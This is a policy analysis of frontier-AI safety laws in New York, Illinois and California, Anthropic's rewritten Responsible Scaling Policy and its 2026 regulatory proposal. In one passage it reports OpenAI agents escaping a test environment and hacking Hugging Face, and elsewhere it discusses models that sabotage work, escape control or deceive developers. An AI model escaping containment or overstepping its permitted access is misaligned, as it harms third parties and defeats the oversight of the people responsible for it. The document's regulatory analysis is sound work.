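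## New York and Illinois: the California model copied and extended, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, New York's legislature passed a tougher bill that would have let the state punish a company for releasing a dangerous model. Governor Kathy Hochul then had most of it replaced with California's wording. Illinois started from much the same text in 2026 and added the independent audits that California had dropped.

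### The bill New York's legislature passed

Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version both houses passed, applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their most advanced models. These companies would have to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

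A developer also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and could not release a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing a serious crime on its own. The attorney general could seek a court order and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

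The first version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, from March 2025, referred to audit reports and had a section on employees' rights. The legislature passed the bill without either.

The ban on release would have applied to the hypothetical Halvorsen AI, which released a model that had answered eighteen of the company's twenty questions about dangerous germs. The attorney general could have argued that the release created an unreasonable risk, even though Halvorsen had followed its own framework and reported the result honestly. A judge would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, because the bill did not define it.

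### Clark's objections and Bores's reply

Anthropic took no official position when the bill passed, but its co-founder Jack Clark criticized it on X, as TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reported. Clark wrote that key definitions were too broad or unclear for companies to know how to comply. He expected the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents to produce a flood of trivial reports. He also worried that the state could punish a company for a flawed safety plan without first letting it correct the plan, and that multimillion-dollar fines for "minor, technical violations" would threaten smaller companies. He preferred a single national rule, but wanted any state bills to be "narrowly focused on transparency".

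Bores called parts of this misleading. He replied that the bill covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on training, and that courts usually keep the largest fines for severe violations. Financial companies already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and the first report could be short. He thought a right to correct violations before any penalty would leave enforcement "effectively toothless". He also found it surprising that a company that so often stressed the urgency of these dangers had barely mentioned them. Gounardes told TechCrunch that the criticism "misses the mark".

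Bores was right about small companies, and the bill tied fines to the severity of the violation. Clark had a better case on incident reporting. One category of reportable incident was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which could describe many ordinary malfunctions. The bill counted such behaviour only if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, but a cautious lawyer with 72 hours to decide might report such a malfunction anyway.

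Clark did not single out the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, although a bill limited to transparency could not have included it. The outline Anthropic published the following month contained no such ban and gave companies 30 days to correct violations.

### The governor's rewrite

A New York governor can sign a bill on the condition that the legislature later amends it. In December 2025, Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with language copied almost word for word from SB 53, according to Issie Lapowsky's report for Transformer (2025). Her version had no ban on release, capped fines at $1 million, and applied to companies based on their revenue instead of their spending on computing power. It also gave companies 15 days to report most incidents, according to David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect.

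Hochul wrote in her approval message that the legislature's bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). Technology lobbyists had also called the ban on release vague, according to WRVO (2025). Although the word "unreasonable" was open to argument, courts routinely apply such standards in injury law, and Hochul could have asked for a definition instead of removing the ban.

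She signed the bill on 19 December after legislators had won some changes to her proposal, and signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is stricter than SB 53 in several ways:

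- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred.
- A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. In SB 53, the company describes how it "approaches" them.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to carry out the act and may add reporting or publication duties.
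- Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a share of its costs before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state.
- The maximum fine rises to $3 million for later violations.

The disclosure statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. Nothing in the act lets the office refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, so filing one is not the same as getting a licence.

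The shorter deadline also achieves less than it seems to, because New York adopted California's narrow definition of an incident. The June bill would have counted the theft of a model's weights as an incident even before anyone was hurt, if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm.

California's text improved on the June bill in other respects. That bill required companies to keep their test results, but the amended act, like SB 53, makes large developers publish summaries of them and report to the state on risks from models they use internally.

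One of Lapowsky's sources complained that the rewrite "let China off the hook" because it dropped a clause on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one). This was probably an exaggeration, since the June bill covered a distilled model that cost more than $5 million only if its developer had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models.

Halvorsen gained more from the change in coverage. As long as its revenue is $300 million, it doesn't have to publish a framework in New York, however much it spends on training.

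### Who wanted the changes

Companies and lobbyists pressed Hochul openly. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) named the trade association NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, which is backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Dayen reported that the investor Ron Conway and Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, had recently held fundraisers for her. The super PAC network Leading the Future released its first advertisement against Bores in the week of her proposal. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," one source told Lapowsky.

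That is only a guess, and Bores had also held a fundraiser for Hochul that raised $250,000. Her spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions. Accounts of what the industry wanted differ. Dayen wrote that Tech:NYC had asked for a bill closer to California's, while Lapowsky's sources recalled that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's language. If they were right, Hochul went further than her state's technology lobby had asked. Tech:NYC nonetheless welcomed the result in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

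Neither Lapowsky nor Dayen named Anthropic among the companies pressing for the rewrite, but it met several of Clark's objections by replacing the definitions he disliked, narrowing the incidents that companies have to report and cutting the maximum fine for a first violation by 90%. It kept the 72-hour deadline and still gave companies no guaranteed period to correct violations. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill when Hochul signed it and told The New York Times that similar laws in two large states were good for policy.

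In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had supported transparency laws in 2025, "helping to pass SB 53 in California, RAISE in NY". He didn't say how it helped. The claim does not fit the legislature's vote on RAISE in June 2025, when Anthropic had no position on the bill and one of its founders was criticizing it in public. It is more plausible for the milder version that Hochul agreed to in December. He also didn't mention that the two versions were very different, or that Anthropic publicly supported only the second.

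### Illinois adds audits

In early 2026, Illinois legislators considered rival bills on liability for AI harms. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have let developers avoid liability for some catastrophes if they had published a safety plan, while Anthropic backed SB 3261, which made developers liable for certain injuries to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, later called the company's blanket support for the bill an oversight and said OpenAI had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

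The legislature turned to a third bill, SB 315, which its sponsors announced on 13 May. Eight days later the Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5, CNHI reported, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Most of it follows the California and New York laws, but from 2028 large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state requires.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's analysis, explains how the audits work. The auditor must have shown competence in the safety of advanced models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements or materially departed from them. Within 30 days of receiving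 the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) called the audit mandate "critically flawed" and argued that neither companies nor auditors could measure such terms as "unreasonable catastrophic risk". Auditors mostly have an easier task than deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, which weakens the objection. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, described their task as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards".

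The easier task also limits what an audit can achieve. Suppose Halvorsen earns $600 million and has to hire an auditor. The auditor confirms that Halvorsen's staff asked all twenty questions, recorded eighteen correct answers and followed the release procedure in the framework. Halvorsen can then publish a favourable audit of a poor test, and some customers may take it as evidence that the model is safe. A company that had skipped the test would be in trouble after an audit, whereas in California or New York the attorney general might never have found out.

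### Why OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill

OpenAI wanted the same rules across the country. Lehane preferred a single federal standard but in the meantime promoted what he called "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national one. CNHI reported that industry lobbyists had urged Illinois legislators to create this kind of "de facto" national standard. OpenAI's president was also helping to fund a super PAC that wanted federal law to override state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*.

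A desire for uniform state rules only partly explains OpenAI's support, because the audits made Illinois different from California and New York. Lehane praised the bill for its "clear expectations" on safety and accountability. OpenAI may also have wanted to repair its reputation after SB 3444, though there is no direct evidence for that.

Anthropic told WIRED that it was the first AI developer to support SB 315. Its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED in another interview that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. This was a change from 2024, when Amodei had worried that audits would bring back enforcement before any harm occurred, and from September 2025, when Anthropic did not ask California to restore the audits it had removed from SB 53. An audit of whether a company keeps its own promises was also easier for Anthropic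 to accept than SB 1047's audits, which would have examined whether developers were taking reasonable care.

By July 2026, Anthropic wanted states to outdo one another with stricter rules, according to Shopifreaks (2026), which summarized a Politico report. Anthropic had endorsed a Massachusetts bill that other large technology companies resisted. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. Illinois does not require its auditors to assess those risks.

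### Whether California's law became a ceiling

During the dispute over Hochul's rewrite, one of Lapowsky's sources said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would "suddenly become the ceiling". After the signing, Bores argued that New York had proved that prediction wrong. He told City & State New York (*Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025) that SB 53 was "merely a first step" and that some in the industry had been trying to present it as the limit.

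The evidence from New York supports the source on the most important point. The legislature had voted to let the state act against a developer for releasing a model that was too dangerous, and Governor Hochul used the text of California's SB 53 to replace that power with disclosure requirements. She praised the result as a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. SB 53 gave her an alternative that was already law and that large developers could hardly call unworkable. Without it, she would have had to draft her own changes, accept the bill or veto it.

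Hochul could realistically have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had done with SB 1047. If the alternative was a veto, California's law may have left New York with a stronger law than it would otherwise have had. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between Hochul's first proposal and a veto, and Lapowsky noted that the companies already had to meet the same requirements in California. But the final act's additions include a second attorney general who can enforce the duties and an office that can expand them.

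Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is harder to blame. No report shows that the endorsement influenced Hochul, and the best-documented pressure on her came from companies and investors that had fought state regulation. Anthropic also later supported stricter bills. But its endorsement helped make SB 53 respectable, and the law's opponents could then present it elsewhere as a reasonable compromise, whatever Anthropic intended.

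Illinois went beyond California within a year, at least on checking whether companies keep their promises. None of the three states' laws prohibits a company from releasing a model on the grounds that it is too dangerous. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that together the laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers offer their models in all three states.

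| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Coverage of the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Duties | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models and internal use, protect whistleblowers | Similar, with a more detailed framework and a disclosure statement every two years, but no whistleblower section | Similar to California's, with a yearly disclosure statement |
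| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, on compliance with the framework requirements |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

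## The first year of legally required frameworks, and Anthropic's rewrite of its own, 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before the New York and Illinois laws, so it provided the first evidence of how companies behave when the law requires a safety framework. Anthropic wrote a new document to comply and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. On 24 February, the company rewrote the RSP and withdrew its implied promise to pause even if other companies did not.

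### The document that binds Anthropic

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. The company was the first major AI developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and models that sabotage work or escape control. It sets out tiers for judging how dangerous a model's abilities are, and describes the company's safeguards and how it protects model weights and responds to incidents.

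Anthropic wrote in the accompanying announcement that this framework would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would remain its voluntary policy. California can therefore fine Anthropic for failing to follow the compliance framework, but not for breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP. A materially false statement in the RSP about catastrophic risk could still violate the law.

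Anthropic says it has two documents because they cover different things. An incident that kills 51 people can count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but the rewritten RSP reserves the word for dangers such as human extinction or the destabilization of global systems. Williams and Freund noted that the rewrite also removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations. The December framework covers all of these.

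Whether or not Anthropic intended it, the separation also lets the company set ambitious goals in the RSP without risking a fine if it misses them. But California may not be able to enforce Anthropic's best-known promises. The February rewrite changed the company's legal duties only if Anthropic also changed the compliance framework.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Under the earlier versions, Anthropic had to keep the risk from its own models acceptable or stop. The 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund point out that the second version, from October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same capability threshold without equivalent protections.

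Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the company's earlier approach with two lists: measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

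The table summarizes the two lists in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its existing level 3 measures | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
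| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Extend the level 3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, which would probably require security against theft by states |
| Sabotage sensitive work that people rely on it to do | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that its models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
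| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Research stronger security, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish risk reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, and no employee, even the chief executive, becomes significantly more able to cause a catastrophe |

In the first row, Anthropic expects to do what it recommends to others. Its plans and recommendations differ much more in the last row, where the company says it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

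Anthropic still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic decides whether either condition is met.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It used that freedom in November, when Amodei announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This step is narrower than a pause in development, which Amodei (2026) still called "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The November decision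 shows that a company can hold back its models without having promised to, but nobody outside Anthropic can make it keep holding them back.

The list of recommendations for the industry is also a proposal for law. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the best way to carry them out was probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In 2024, it had asked California not to judge the content of a developer's protocol before any harm occurred.

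### Rewriting a promise instead of breaking it

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework but lets the developer change it. Suppose the hypothetical Halvorsen AI, now large enough for the law's main duties to apply, has promised in its framework to hold back any model that answers all twenty of its questions about dangerous germs. The next model answers all twenty. If Halvorsen releases it under this framework, California can seek a fine. Its managers therefore replace the test with forty harder questions, of which the model answers 31, and keep the rule that only a perfect score blocks release. They release the model and publish the new framework three weeks later, explaining that the old test was out of date.

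Halvorsen has complied with the law. Its explanation may be true, since tests of dangerous abilities go out of date quickly. The attorney general could object if the explanation was dishonest, but not because the new test was too lenient to be safe.

Anthropic's rewrite of its own framework limits how much its argument for laws like SB 53 can prove. In its December announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would keep companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or "as competition intensifies". Two months later, it withdrew its best-known commitment and gave competition as the main reason.

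Anthropic did this openly, however, and the December claim was about transparency practices. A company can stop disclosing information, such as its test results, or it can lower a standard, for instance by releasing a model it would previously have held back. SB 53 prevents large developers from withdrawing the disclosures it requires, but it lets them lower their standards if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

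In February, Anthropic began disclosing more but weakened its promises about future safeguards, though it left its existing safeguards in place. It introduced risk reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and can cover models that only its own staff use. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, with redactions. Williams and Freund found the information in them broadly consistent with what SB 53 requires companies to send to the state, but the summaries sent to the state are confidential.

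Earlier changes also lowered standards openly. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 protections, Anthropic decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, not from an employee stealing one. Because Anthropic published this reasoning, readers can dispute it. By July 2026, the RSP had gone through nine versions, five of them that year.

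A law could forbid developers to weaken their frameworks, but developers would then promise less at the start, and mistakes would be harder to correct. A more modest rule would require them to publish a change before relying on it. Anthropic already promises to publish each new version of the RSP on or before the day it takes effect, which is stricter than the 30 days SB 53 allows for a compliance framework. If California adopted Anthropic's rule, Halvorsen would have to announce its new test before releasing the model.

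### Karnofsky's reassessment

Holden Karnofsky, who in 2023 had hoped that company policies would serve as a testbed for regulation, led the rewrite. In his defence of it, he judged that a duty to have some policy like the RSP made up a large part of the most promising legislation, but that no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in certain circumstances.

He explained that policymakers, in his experience, wanted to know whether a safety measure was feasible without unduly slowing the industry, so it was much easier to require something developers already did than something nobody did. He concluded that companies should adopt more measures that reduce risk without slowing them down, and that regulators could then make these compulsory over time. He still wanted the RSP to describe a more demanding system in case the politics changed, something like American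 drug regulation, in which the developer has to show that its product is safe.

The state laws largely fit his account. SB 53 required frameworks and system cards after several companies had published them voluntarily. Illinois will require outside audits of whether developers follow their frameworks, and Anthropic already promises a roughly yearly outside review of whether it has followed the RSP's main procedures.

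But Karnofsky understated how close legislators had come to stricter rules, and those rules did not depend on a company having paused. New York's legislature voted in 2025 to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Hochul removed the ban when she replaced the bill's text. Signatories to the EU's code of practice commit not to proceed when risks are unacceptable, although they decide for themselves which risks are acceptable.

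His method also gives companies much influence over what the law can require. A company has little commercial reason to adopt a safeguard that would delay its products by a year, so such a safeguard would rarely become common practice or a legal requirement. Karnofsky did not claim that voluntary policies could keep risks low. He thought regulators might dismiss the industry's recommendations as empty talk once companies stopped promising to follow them, or conclude that they could not leave the matter to companies, and he considered both views mostly true.

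Karnofsky also argued that the old promise had made Anthropic's risk assessments less reliable. If the company had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to pause at great cost, so he felt strong pressure to find that models fell short. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

The same problem can arise under SB 53. A developer chooses its own threshold, tests its model and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the state can fine the developer for not doing what it promised. The more burdensome the promise, the more tempted the developer is to interpret the results in its own favor. Karnofsky's solution for Anthropic was to drop the promise, but a legislature could keep it and have someone else judge the results, much as Anthropic recommends for the industry as a whole.

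### The case against the rewrite

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it openly. They preferred dropping it openly because a company that relied on the exception would have been tempted to play down the danger its own models added. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

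They still thought that dropping the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a convincing warning to governments. A report in which the company concluded that the danger was too high, but released the model anyway, would attract less attention.

Many developers had modeled their frameworks on the RSP, and Williams and Freund feared that some would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. This concern matters for the law because SB 53 enforces whatever each company puts in its framework. If the leading companies all weakened theirs, the legal standard in California would fall without a vote in the legislature.

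Williams and Freund also argued that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, it should have campaigned harder for strong rules, because if no company can reasonably be careful alone, only regulation can solve the problem. They acknowledged that the political climate was difficult. They complained, too, that the company was "grading its own homework". The new RSP requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report omits important information and covers a model that can automate AI research. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review.

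Other critics were angrier about the broken trust. They had understood the promise to pause as binding, and Williams and Freund agreed that Anthropic had failed to correct that impression. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression but called the commitments "implied" and stressed that the company could always revise them. The word "implied" is generous to Anthropic, which wrote in version 3.0 that its previous policy had "committed" it to reducing risks to acceptable levels, regardless of what other developers did.

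One reader of Karnofsky's defence had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments sooner or later, but was more saddened that Karnofsky seemed to avoid responsibility for the state of regulation, as Amodei had. Karnofsky treated the lack of political will as a given when he judged the rewrite. His critics thought a company with Anthropic's influence could have done more to change it. Anthropic did call for binding rules that June.

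### The hack that California's law did not cover

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials found the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. Most kinds of incident must be reported only if someone is hurt, and the law's exception for models that deceive their developers is narrow. Wiener said that Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law.

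The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 might have covered the hack, because it required companies to report some behaviour that no user had requested, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI could have disputed whether the hack showed enough added risk to require a report. The hack, a break-in at another company's computers, was more serious than the trivial incidents that Jack Clark had expected companies to report in large numbers under this rule.

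California's interpretation of SB 53 could matter elsewhere because New York copied the law's definition of an incident. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and others (2026) argued that California's decisions in carrying out the law would affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the hack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more generally. SB 53 does not require independent audits, so such an investigation is one way for the state to find out whether a developer has followed its framework.

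OpenAI did not have to report the hack, but it could still have broken SB 53, because its framework must also cover the risks of using its own models. California could seek a fine if OpenAI left out a particular safeguard it had promised for its test environments. The agents' escape alone would not breach OpenAI's duty to follow the framework if the company had done everything it promised.

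## Anthropic's call for binding rules, June 2026

On 10 June 2026, Dario Amodei called for laws that go "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI". In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that the US government should be able to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic published a detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, the same day. Two days later, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its two newest models, using a procedure that had little in common with the one Anthropic had proposed.

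### Why Amodei changed his position

Amodei still thought disclosure laws had been the right choice earlier, when the science was too young for detailed rules, and he cited the RSP as evidence. He wrote that when a company sets itself rigid requirements for future models, some requirements that hardly matter can take up 95 percent of its compliance work, while the requirements omit some of the biggest risks.

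He also gave a political reason. Most policymakers and companies wanted to leave AI alone, so disclosure laws and export controls on chips "felt like all that was possible". A company can accept a weak law for this reason and still believe a stronger one would be better, but in 2024 Anthropic had told California that stronger enforcement was a bad idea in itself. The essay also leaves out liability, which Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal.

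Amodei's main evidence that circumstances had changed was Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking abilities Anthropic had announced in April. It had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to the summary accompanying his essay. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from models acting on their own might come shortly after.

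He now wanted the government to regulate the most advanced models like aircraft, through an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to submit their models to technical testing and audits, and the government could block or reverse a release. He added that models might need stricter rules if they came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, but he did not want to write those rules in advance. In August 2024, he had used the aerospace industry to make the opposite point, arguing that prescriptive rules work in mature industries and that AI was not one yet.

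### Whether Mythos met Anthropic's condition

Anthropic's earlier statements contain two rough conditions for binding rules. The risks had to become clearer, and people had to agree on good ways to test for and reduce them. Anthropic had never named a finding that would show the time was right for such rules.

For hacking, Mythos largely meets the first condition. Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as powerful, but OpenAI later reached a similar judgment about one of its own models. For biological weapons and loss of control, the essay mostly offers forecasts.

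The second condition is less clearly met. Anthropic (2026) called the discipline of evaluating and governing advanced AI "young" in the framework and acknowledged that no mature system of independent evaluators existed. Later that month, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the industry had no agreed way to describe the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards.

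The danger had grown faster than the science, and Amodei decided that governments could no longer wait. That was a good reason to change his mind, and the timing fits his 2024 estimate of when prescriptive rules might make sense. But an agency takes time to build, as an online commenter pointed out in 2024, when Anthropic was asking California to remove the proposed agency from SB 1047.

Anthropic had argued that legislators would learn from disclosure laws where they needed stricter rules. But Amodei's best new evidence came from Anthropic's tests of its own model, and he cited nothing that the state laws had revealed about another company. California's law had been in force for only five months.

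### What the framework asks of developers

The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. In *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, The Next Web expected these criteria to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic suggested that a threshold based on models' abilities might eventually work better.

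The duties concentrate on four risks:

- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could accelerate the other three

Unlike Anthropic's 2025 outline, the list leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear harm.

A developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a system card with each major model. At least every six months, it would also publish a risk report on what its models can do, how someone could use those abilities to cause a catastrophe, and how much risk remains after its safeguards. The report would have to cover models that only the developer's own staff use if they are substantially riskier than the ones it sells. The public version should allow outsiders to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion.

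Each developer would also have to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's view of the risk. This would be a much bigger job than an Illinois auditor's. Anthropic foresaw that companies would look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases.

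Developers would have to protect their models and training systems against outsiders and their own staff, test those defences regularly, and give the agency details on request. The framework calls for security that matches the consequences of a theft or other breach, but doesn't specify which attackers the defences must stop.

Anthropic also reversed its position on whistleblowers. In 2024, it had tried to narrow California's protection for them. The framework would give contractors, too, access to an anonymous reporting channel, and would protect anyone who reports to the authorities in good faith.

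The penalties would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue, though Anthropic named no percentage. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August, so a fine of 1 percent would be $650 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

The rule on incidents is less impressive. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, which California does not require. But the rest of the framework's definition of an incident closely follows California's narrow one, so it would probably not have made OpenAI report the Hugging Face hack either, unless the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

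### How the government could block a model

Amodei wrote in his essay that the government should have the power to block models. The framework is more tentative about that power. It recommends the penalties and whistleblower rules outright, but presents the blocking power as a set of "possible approaches" and allows legislators to begin with something lighter.

Under the main option, an agency could act in four situations: the developer had not published the required documents, its evaluator was biased or unqualified, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek a fine or stop the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

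Anthropic suggested three kinds of protection against abuse:

- **Courts.** The agency would have to sue instead of imposing a remedy itself. In an emergency it might act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.
- **Limited grounds.** The agency could act only in the four listed situations, and not on its own opinion of the risk.
- **Equal treatment.** The agency would hold models with equivalent abilities to the same standard, and developers could challenge its decisions in a fast court procedure.

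Suppose Halvorsen AI, the hypothetical company with $600 million in AI revenue, again releases a model that answered eighteen of the company's twenty questions about dangerous germs. The evaluator runs better tests, finds that the model would help an amateur make a weapon, and publishes this finding. The agency can now go to court. Under the state laws, Halvorsen could have kept selling the model.

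The framework requires developers to publish a system card when they release a model, but they do not have to wait for an evaluator's review before selling it. This makes the framework weaker than Amodei's comparison suggests, because an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it.

The framework also departs from the RSP's recommendations for the industry, which put the burden of proof on the developer. Under the framework, the agency can block a properly evaluated model only after somebody has found it dangerous. If Halvorsen's evaluator could not decide whether a model was dangerous, the model would stay on the market.

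### How much of the framework was already Anthropic's practice

Much of the disclosure part would apply to other developers what Anthropic was doing in 2026. Anthropic's RSP already promised a risk report every three to six months, and the proposed law would require one from competitors every six months. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the goals Anthropic set itself in February was to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder" with rules that become stricter as the risk grows.

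The proposal on independent evaluation goes further than the RSP, which requires an outside review only in limited circumstances or at the request of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In April, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to approve the reviewers. The framework would require Anthropic to undergo regular outside reviews even if neither it nor the Trust wanted them. This would address Williams and Freund's concern about self-reporting.

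The RSP has no equivalent to the powers to fine developers and block their models, so Anthropic was asking legislators to create powers that it had never tested in its own prototype for regulation.

### Three positions in two years

| Subject | July 2024, on SB 1047 | July 2025, disclosure outline | June 2026, Advanced AI Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-harm enforcement | Only for missing, unpublished or ignored protocols, false statements, and imminent catastrophic risk | Penalties for material violations, after 30 days to correct them | Penalties for false statements and neglected duties, and ways to block or deter dangerous models |
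| Regulator | No new agency | None, with enforcement by an attorney general | An agency that reviews evaluations, receives incident reports and may write rules |
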